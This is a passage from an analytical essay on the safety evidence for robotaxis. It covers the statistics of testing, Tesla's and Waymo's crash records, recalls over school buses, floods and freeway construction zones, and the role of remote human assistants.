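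Developers still cannot drive these distances before release, as Kalra and Paddock concluded, but fleets are now larger. *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, a 2026 blog post from Live in the Future, puts Waymo's driving at 4 million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 11 billion in about 53 years. But most of those miles come from running a taxi service, so developers get the evidence after the cars are on the road. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it says this is still too little to judge fatal crashes separately. Koopman, quoted in *More On Robotaxis* (2026), thought a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

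### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, he took this as support for driving with cameras alone, without the laser sensors, radar and detailed maps that other experts had called necessary.

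*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. According to Smart Cities Dive, the study found that human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 0.38 × 4.06, or 1.54, such crashes in 380,000 miles. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, average human drivers would have matched a record of no police-reported crashes over that distance with probability e^(−1.54), or 21%.

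The amount of testing needed depends heavily on which kinds of crash count as failures. Waymo publishes human drivers' rates for several kinds of crash in the cities where it operates, and the RAND report gives a human rate for deaths.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Clean miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 4.06 | 21% | 0.7 million |
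| Any injury | 3.77 | 24% | 0.8 million |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 54% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 92% | 14 million |
| Death (people killed) | 0.0109 | 99.6% | 275 million |

Tesla did not define "notable". If it meant a crash with a serious injury, almost any group of drivers would have matched the record. Elluswamy also said that in the incidents Tesla did report, others hit its cars while they were stationary. The human rates include such crashes regardless of fault. If even one of these incidents was serious enough for a police report, the right comparison is the share of human drivers who would have at most one such crash, which is 54%.

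The chance of a clean record also depends on location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. At those rates, the chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash would be 48% in Phoenix and 8% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Tesla started, it would be 29%. Live in the Future got 35% from an older injury rate, and cited a Reuters report that in several newer cities Tesla kept to quieter neighbourhoods away from the centre, which would make a clean record even more likely.

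The human rates are also uncertain, because American drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for this. Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the reports. Whichever method is used, Tesla's 380,000 miles couldn't settle whether cameras are enough, because they were compatible with cars much safer than human drivers and with cars somewhat more dangerous.

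### Why more testing buys less and less

Some industries need failure rates far below anything on the roads. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test shows about such a system if the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability. Their answer is that after t hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another s hours is:

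t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running another thousand without failing, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without a failure to get even odds of a billion more. An observer who already has good reasons to trust the design can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

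Fixing faults as testing finds them helps less than one might expect. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. The faults that cause failures most often show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. All of this evidence comes from software written by hand.

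Engineers can sometimes test a physical part faster by overloading it. A beam that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal one. Software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that handles a difficult combination may still fail on one that looks easy.

### What the numbers assume

All these calculations treat the test as a fair sample of later use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another. The Michigan researcher Henry Liu told the journalist David Zipper that most of Waymo's driving had been on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, which makes a comparison with all human driving unfair. Waymo tries to correct for this by weighting the human rates towards the areas where its cars drive most, but it can't correct for conditions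 that its record barely contains, such as snow. Even a test that matches the averages can miss rare cases. It could contain the right share of wet and dry roads and still leave out the damp road in Koopman's example.

The 3/n bound also assumes that failures are independent, and in a fleet they often aren't. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. Cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same place. If failures always came in threes, n miles without a failure would bound the failure rate at 9/n instead of 3/n.

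If a program and its backup each failed once in 1,000 uses, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million uses. But when researchers had separate teams write programs for the same job, combining the programs reduced failures much less than this calculation predicts, because some inputs were hard for all the teams.

The software also has to stay the same. In November 2026, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objected that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of the miles in its safety statistics. Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown, and that it assesses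 every new release separately.

Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes Waymo has prevented so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest release. Suppose a company drove 16 million miles a month and replaced its software every month. A month without a death would show only that the current version's death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. To say more, the company has to assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. That may usually be true, but a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good. Waymo had already made corrections after similar freeway incidents in May 2026, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

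On a system-safety mailing list, Koopman said that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong. Another participant agreed but still thought the calculation was worth doing assuming ideal conditions, because many safety claims, including Tesla's, fail even then.

### Looking for danger instead of waiting for it

The simplest shortcut is to count something more common than the outcome of interest. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and other researchers count near misses, such as hard braking or cars coming within a second of a collision. If human drivers had 1,000 near misses for every crash, researchers could learn more from near misses over a few thousand miles than from crashes over a few hundred thousand. But they would have to assume that the ratio is the same for software. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes may be deadlier than similar crashes in ordinary cars because fewer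 passengers will wear seat belts. Near misses are even less reliable for unfamiliar objects, because a car that doesn't recognise an overturned trailer won't brake hard for it and may have no near misses before it crashes.

Developers can also test software in simulations of past crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software in the simulations. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes. It doesn't cover the situations that people handle easily and software doesn't, which are the ones the long-tail argument is about.

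A more general method is to simulate dangerous events far more often than they occur and then correct for the exaggeration. The calculation for each kind of event is:

crashes per mile = events per mile × chance of a crash in each event

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the software crashes in one of every 100 such cases. That makes one crash per 10 million miles. Observing 30 of these crashes on the road would take about 300 million miles, but a simulator could produce them in 3,000 cut-ins. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that trains the surrounding simulated cars to make dangerous moves at the moments that matter most. They reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

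The gain depends on knowing how often each event happens, on simulated drivers and sensors behaving like real ones, and on the list of events being complete. If hazards missing from the simulator cause two crashes per 10 million miles, the true rate in this example is three times the estimate, and running the simulator longer won't reveal the error.

Designers can instead avoid having to prove that any single program is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear plants that barred safety analysts from assuming that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure could support that figure. Separate protective mechanisms had to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

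## Did rare situations keep driverless cars off the road?

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, took another five years to offer the public driverless rides, at first only in suburbs of Phoenix. By September 2026 its service covered 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Two months later California banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

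### What the promoters promised

Promoters of driverless cars often gave dates, so their forecasts are easy to score.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, March 2015: his 11-year-old son should not need a driving licence | Late 2019 | No company offered driverless rides to the general public |
| Ford, August 2016: a robotaxi without a steering wheel in commercial service | 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
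| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | 4,488 cars and over half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
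| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla had none |

All six forecasts missed. Urmson described a goal and Waymo said "up to", but anyone who believed them would have expected driverless cars years before they came. Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five years late. Half a million rides a week is only about 70,000 a day.

These forecasts were among the boldest of the period, and people remember them partly because they failed. Other promoters were more careful. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said in November 2018 that driverless cars would take decades to become widespread and would always have some limits.

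### How did Brooks do?

On 1 January 2018, when several of these promises had not yet come due, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. He went through them again in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Driverless taxi service | No earlier than | Position in November 2026 |
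|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, or wrong by three months |
| In 10 major US cities, over wider areas | 2025 | Right |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open, but very likely right |
| In one major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | 2032 | Disputed |
| On all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

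A forecast of this kind can't fail if the event comes late or never comes, but Brooks's early dates were also close to the actual dates. In June 2022 Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, at night and in good weather, which is almost exactly the service he had described for 2021 or later. The three months in the table refer to Waymo's opening near Phoenix in October 2020, which counts against him only if those suburbs are a major city. Waymo served five major cities in 2025, so the forecast about ten cities also held. Someone who had written 2035 on every line would have got those two wrong.

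Brooks has marked the 50-city forecast as correct eighteen months early because he doesn't see how Waymo could go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. He is probably right, but he should wait until the forecast's date to score it.

Waymo now appears to offer the service described in Brooks's disputed prediction. Since June 2024, anyone in San Francisco has been able to order a car with an empty driver's seat to an address of their choice. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong by about eight years, because it allowed for a restricted area and set no condition about remote help.

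Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone was promising cars that would drive themselves, and that Waymo hasn't delivered this. He points out that its service relies on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way when it can't determine how to proceed, and gig workers shut doors that passengers left open. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what people had promised. By this standard, there is still no driverless taxi service, and the prediction remains open until 2032.

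He is right that many promoters left out these workers. But customer agents and people who close car doors don't help with driving, and ordinary taxi firms have dispatchers too, so his objection depends on the remote staff, who advise the car rather than steer it. In the same post, he counts services with remote staff towards the 50 cities because, he says, the world has changed. He expects to win that prediction anyway, but the same concession on the disputed one would make him lose it.

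I think we should judge Brooks's forecast by its plain wording, as we did Musk's 2020 forecast of "basic functionality". An ordinary person in 2018 who saw an empty car arrive at the door would have called it driverless. By that standard Brooks was wrong, and his point about remote staff is relevant to the claim about help instead.

Gary Marcus's forecasts are harder to score because he gave few dates. His 2016 warning about snow, New York drivers and parades didn't rule out a service in fifteen other places. Something like the parade happened on 4 July 2026, when crowds went to see the fireworks around the Golden Gate Bridge. Brooks blames Waymo for traffic jams that lasted hours across the north side of San Francisco that day. The jams fit Marcus's warning, but almost any outcome would, because he didn't say how often such trouble would occur.

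### How much less do Waymo's cars crash?

Waymo says that in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. Sataua adds that Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The human figure is an estimate of how many crashes people would have had over the same miles. Waymo's researchers divide the number of police-reported crashes in the areas where its cars operate by estimates of how far people drove there. They adjust this rate for location and unreported injuries, then multiply it by Waymo's mileage. At the average rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,020 in 271 million miles. Waymo had 82% fewer, or about 180. At the rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, people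 would have had about 57, compared with about three for Waymo.

Waymo is evaluating its own safety, which could bias the results. The crash counts are fairly safe from this bias, because companies must report crashes to the federal government and anyone can download the reports. The human rates depend more on judgement. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would drop by about a third, but Waymo's advantage would still be about 73%, down from 82%.

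In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an analysis of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest improvement at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% rarer than for human drivers. Peer review gives some assurance about the method, but Waymo employees did the analysis.

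Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. In 2024 researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline from more than 500,000 claims. They expected human drivers to cause 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance. Waymo's cars had nine and two. Liability claims depend on fault, which the crash counts ignore, so this comparison comes closer to measuring who drove badly. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent car models, since including old cars without automatic braking would make Waymo look better. Its advantage barely changed, with 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo took part in this study too, and two injury claims are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

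Other objections are that most of the miles come from slower city streets, the software keeps changing, and deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, accepts human drivers as a starting point but told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. His standard concerns what the public should accept, and a 95% reduction in serious crashes comes close to meeting it.

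I find the evidence that driverless cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets convincing, because the difference is far larger than any known correction. But all these figures count only collisions, so they leave out cases such as a car driving between the cones into a closed lane without hitting anyone.

### School buses and floods

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo later recognised this as the first known case of a fault that had led to 12 citations but no collisions by mid-November. The company explained the cause to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how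 the cars predicted others' behaviour. The software then treated some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they moved off.

Waymo installed a fix in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo usually corrects by updating the software, without bringing the cars in.

A letter from the Austin school district listed 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. In December the district set out buses with flashing lights so that Waymo could record them. *Wired* reported that this didn't work, and Waymo's cars passed more stopped buses in Austin in January 2026. Waymo had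 described a fault in what the car did after it had stopped. More recordings of buses wouldn't necessarily correct that, though they should have helped if the cars had simply seen too few school buses.

Human drivers don't always stop either. Bus drivers' one-day counts suggest that American motorists illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. The robotaxis' mistake was unusual mainly in its form, since few people stop properly for a bus and then drive on because they think they are holding it up.

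The empty car in the San Antonio flood of April 2026 had also detected the problem. On a road with a 40 mph limit, it slowed down for the water but kept going. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it kept the 3,791 recalled vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This restriction reduced the danger but did not train the cars to handle floods.

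### Emergency scenes and police

Driverless cars had caused trouble at emergency scenes long before this. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had counted 55 incidents that year in which they got in the way of its crews. The cars came from more than one company, and most of the incidents involved blocked roads or hoses rather than injuries.

The most damaging incident happened that October, when a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. Few human drivers would move the car after hitting someone without first checking where the person was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi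 business in December 2024.

The accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian is the clearest case of a rare situation taking a driverless fleet off the road. It wasn't the only reason, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging. A company with a better relationship with its regulator might have kept its cars on the road after the same accident.

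Waymo's difficulties with police were less serious. In November 2026 one of its cars tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on a freeway in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police because an officer weaving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

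The cars also had trouble with officers directing traffic by hand. They might stop when an officer signalled them to, then fail to stay stopped. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had fixed this in software by the time it filed the recall.

### Why Waymo left the freeways twice

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo limited its freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The next day, the company stopped freeway driving nationwide.

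In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that some cars hadn't recognised the construction zone. Others had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so they treated the closed lane as the better choice. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them higher among hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also arranged for more remote human help. It told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

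Despite the repair, Waymo recorded eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. It announced the order on 17 November, calling the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson cited the workers and equipment in the construction zones and the corrections that had followed the May incidents. The order lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction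 site caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets too, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one concerning hand signals and the other closed freeway lanes. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. At the end of November, the only remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

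Construction zones are common, but they differ in how workers arrange the cones, where the signs stand, and what else is happening on the road. In 2018, Phil Koopman warned of an endless supply of surprises. Waymo's experience on freeways looks slightly different, in that the same general problem returned after each fix. Presumably each new closure differed in some way from the ones the engineers had dealt with.

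The reported causes also differ from Koopman's example of the unrecognised trailer. In the school-bus, flood and hand-signal failures, the cars started with a correct observation but misjudged how long to act on it or how much weight to give it against something else. A developer can collect pictures of every object on the road and still have this problem, because the objects and circumstances that a car may have to weigh against one another can combine in so many ways.

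### How can a safer fleet make stranger mistakes?

Most crashes by human drivers have ordinary causes, such as distraction, alcohol, speeding or a misjudged gap. Alcohol and phones don't impair a robotaxi, and its sensors cover all directions at once. It can therefore avoid a large share of common crashes even if it doesn't handle rare situations well.

We can't tell from an 82% reduction in injury crashes what share of a fleet's crashes are of a kind that people almost never have. Suppose human drivers have 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles, all of familiar kinds. A fleet avoids 90% of these, which leaves about 38, and it also has 30 of the unusual kind. Its total of 68 is 82% below the human figure, but nearly half of those crashes are unusual. Waymo hasn't published a split like this, and its true share of unusual crashes may be much smaller.

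The strange mistakes may also be too rare to affect the average. The 11 incidents with closed lanes happened over 40 days. If Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week, that is about one incident every two million miles, or about 150 years of driving for a typical American. Only some of those miles were on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile was higher, but a passenger would still be very unlikely to experience one. A regulator, though, has to consider the whole fleet, which had about two incidents a week, and the road workers who were in the way.

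The number of incidents also grows with the fleet. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) connects the company's expansion with new situations that its cars aren't prepared for. New cities do bring new situations, but a rising count alone doesn't show that rare cases are becoming a bigger problem. A fleet that drives twice as far will have twice as many incidents even if its cars are no worse.

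### Which claims held for driving?

The barrier claim, that learned systems would never be good enough for general use, has failed for city streets in the places Waymo serves. The company carries paying passengers on more than half a million trips a week, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. The standard of parity with human drivers predates these results, since Kalra and Paddock were already using it in 2016. The claim that no such car will ever drive everywhere in all conditions is still open. Waymo's cars currently stay off freeways and avoid some roads when floods are likely. They also rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and remote staff, so it is unclear how far their success on city streets counts as a success for learning.

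The prediction of delay was much more accurate. All the promoters' dates in the table passed without the promised result, and most were wrong by years. It is harder to show that rare cases caused the delay. Money and regulation also mattered, and companies needed time to gather evidence of safety even if their cars were already good. Still, a Google car took a blind passenger through Austin in 2015. If ordinary driving had been the main obstacle, that ride should have come near the end of the work, not near the beginning. I think rare cases explain a good part of the delay over the following decade, though nobody has measured how much. Brooks, a sceptic, also got a date wrong. He expected taxis with free choice of destination no earlier than 2032, which was too late by about as much as the promoters' dates were too early.

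The residual-failure claim has held, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Floods and school buses are poor examples because human drivers make similar mistakes, very often in the case of school buses. The Cruise dragging and the car that tried to pass the traffic break are much better examples. Construction closures are probably good examples too, since seven human drivers in a row would be unlikely to steer between the same cones. But drunk and distracted drivers also enter work zones, and without a per-mile rate for human drivers, nobody can say how much worse the robotaxis are.

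## How much of the driverless record is due to learning alone?

Waymo's cars learn most of their driving from data, but the company adds maps, safety checks and human advisers. Because its crash record reflects how well all of these work together, we can't tell from it how the same neural networks would drive by themselves, so it doesn't test what critics predicted about purely learned systems.

### What does a Waymo car contain?

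Waymo described its approach in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Its engineers first built many small modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. These became hard to maintain, so Waymo replaced them with a few large networks, which it uses to train smaller ones that run efficiently in the car. It now prefers to learn what matters in a scene from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors", meaning assumptions that engineers build in by hand.

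Learning has therefore taken over more of the driving, but several other parts remain.

| Part | What it does | Does it come from learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Large driving networks | Turn sensor readings into a proposed path | Yes |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | Read signs and colours, measure distances with lasers, and track speeds through rain or fog | No, but networks interpret the readings |
| Prepared maps | Give the car a detailed memory of the street | Partly, since AI software keeps them up to date |
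| Vision-language model | Interprets odd scenes | Yes |
| Validation layer | Blocks proposed paths that break a limit or risk a collision | Partly |
| Remote assistants | Answer questions from the car | No |

A purely learned system could use lidar and radar, which attract the most argument, since they give a network more information to learn from. The maps, the validation layer and the assistants matter more here, because each can make up for something the driving networks haven't learned.

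Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, for situations far outside the usual driving data, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash. It trained the model with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Waymo's model is too slow to control a car and poor at spatial reasoning, so faster networks do the driving while it supplies hints about what is going on.

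Gary Marcus thinks AI systems should handle outliers with symbols and rules. Waymo handles them, at least in part, with a second network trained on a wider range of material, which is closer to what Liu and Feng suggested. Waymo gives no figures for how much that network's hints help. The hints evidently didn't solve the problem Waymo chose as its example, because three months later the company recalled cars that could fail to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals.

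The validation layer is a separate program that checks every path the driving networks propose. It is supposed to block any path that would break a traffic law, exceed a physical limit or risk a collision. Waymo says the layer also uses AI, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules. But it can only block a path if it detects the problem. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in May 2026 and again in November, so the layer evidently did not block those paths. It may have missed the closures too, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

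Waymo uses two more tools during development, but they aren't part of the car, so a system developed with them can still be purely learned. One is a closed-loop simulator, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. If the car swerves to avoid someone cutting across three lanes, the other simulated drivers respond, whereas recorded traffic would carry on as before. The other is an AI "critic", which looks for bad driving in the simulations and in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week. Engineers then collect data on the problems it finds and retrain the networks.

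### Waymo's case against end-to-end driving

Some of Waymo's rivals want to do without most of this. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that the company had tried the same tools and concluded that a purely end-to-end system falls short of its "safety bar" once a fleet is as large as Waymo's.

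Waymo objects that nobody can easily tell how such a network reached a decision, and that even the best AI models still make things up. These errors matter more in a car, which has to act on the first answer, than in a chatbot, whose user can ask again.

Scale matters because a larger fleet encounters rare mistakes more often. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a dangerous mistake that occurred once in 10 million miles would happen about every two and a half weeks. A fleet that drove 100,000 miles a week would go almost two years between such mistakes, and its owner might believe the problem didn't exist.

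Waymo has more driverless experience than any of these rivals, so its verdict deserves some weight. But Thirumalai gave no failure rates for the end-to-end versions and didn't say how safe they had to be, so outsiders can't tell whether they fell short narrowly or by a lot. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. As Axios noted, the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing. If a single network with cameras were enough, newer companies could catch up much faster.

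### What do the remote assistants do?

On 4 February 2026 Waymo told a Senate hearing that some of the people who advise its cars work in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies the day before, asking how their remote assistants operate. All seven replied by letter, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

A Waymo car sends a request when something is ambiguous. The request may be about whether the cabin is clean, or which way to go around an obstacle. An agent answers, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Agents don't watch the cars continuously and can't steer them, though they have a tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane on a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering at a fixed angle. In its letter, Waymo said that nobody had used this tool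 outside training.

About 70 agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, which is too few for people to be secretly driving them. The ratio is much weaker evidence of how often the cars need advice. All seven companies refused to disclose that, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

The staffing figures set an upper limit on how often agents help the cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 4 million miles a week, that is about 10 seconds of staff time per mile, even if no agent is ever idle. If each answer took an agent 30 seconds, Waymo's cars could get at most one about every three miles. The true rate must be lower, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it is one answer every five miles or one every 500. The cars also make more requests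 than agents answer because, according to Waymo, they resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies.

Waymo calls this advice, and says its cars sometimes ask for it even when they could confidently proceed. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Phil Koopman thinks the companies understate the assistants' role, and at least one incident supports him. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

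Koopman gives the example of a car that can't tell whether a traffic light is red and sends the question to a remote assistant. If the assistant gets it wrong, the car has no good way to catch the error. It can still avoid hitting something in the junction, but whether it runs the light depends on the assistant's answer.

### When does remote help work?

Koopman describes today's robotaxis as hybrids of a computer driver and a human one, and gives four conditions for the combination to be safe:

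1. The car has to know when to ask. This is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations that their training didn't cover.
2. The assistant has to understand what is going on, which may mean looking at what happened before the request. A live picture of a person lying on the ground doesn't show whether the car hit them or they tripped.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control to fix the problem. Getting a clear picture of a complicated scene may take tens of seconds, while traffic keeps moving.
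4. The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, since the car often can't correct them.

The first condition brings back the long-tail problem. Some of the Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in spring 2026 hadn't recognised the construction zone, so nothing prompted them to request help. Human help is most useful when the car identifies a case as unusual, but it does nothing when the car misclassifies the case as ordinary, and adding more assistants wouldn't change that.

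Koopman also writes that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. That is nearly true by definition, because any mistake the car makes by itself counts as a failure to request help in time. The list is more useful for finding what went wrong in a particular incident. In the school bus case, the car did request help, and the fourth condition failed.

### The San Francisco power cut

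A company can meet all four conditions for each car and still not have enough assistants. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent an assistant requests to confirm that it was safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that some of the delayed replies added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo suspended the service that evening, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.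 An article by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard to organise if the system treats each car separately.

A queue for help can form quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask an agent for help once per hour of driving, and each answer takes one minute. About 16 agents would be busy at any time. If a power cut made each car ask after every five minutes of driving, keeping up would take about 170 agents. With only 70, each car would wait around eight minutes for every answer, possibly in the middle of a junction.

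The cars had the right rule for dark signals and seem to have applied it in most cases, so the signals weren't the sort of surprise that critics of learned systems usually have in mind. It was unusual, though, for so many cars to request confirmation at the same moment. Estimates of rare events usually treat them as independent, as the calculations for crash testing do, but a power cut, flood or earthquake affects a whole city at once. If it also takes down the mobile network, the cars can't reach an assistant at all. Waymo later updated its fleet with more context about regional power cuts, which should reduce the number of requests during the next one.

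### Is Tesla a test of learning alone?

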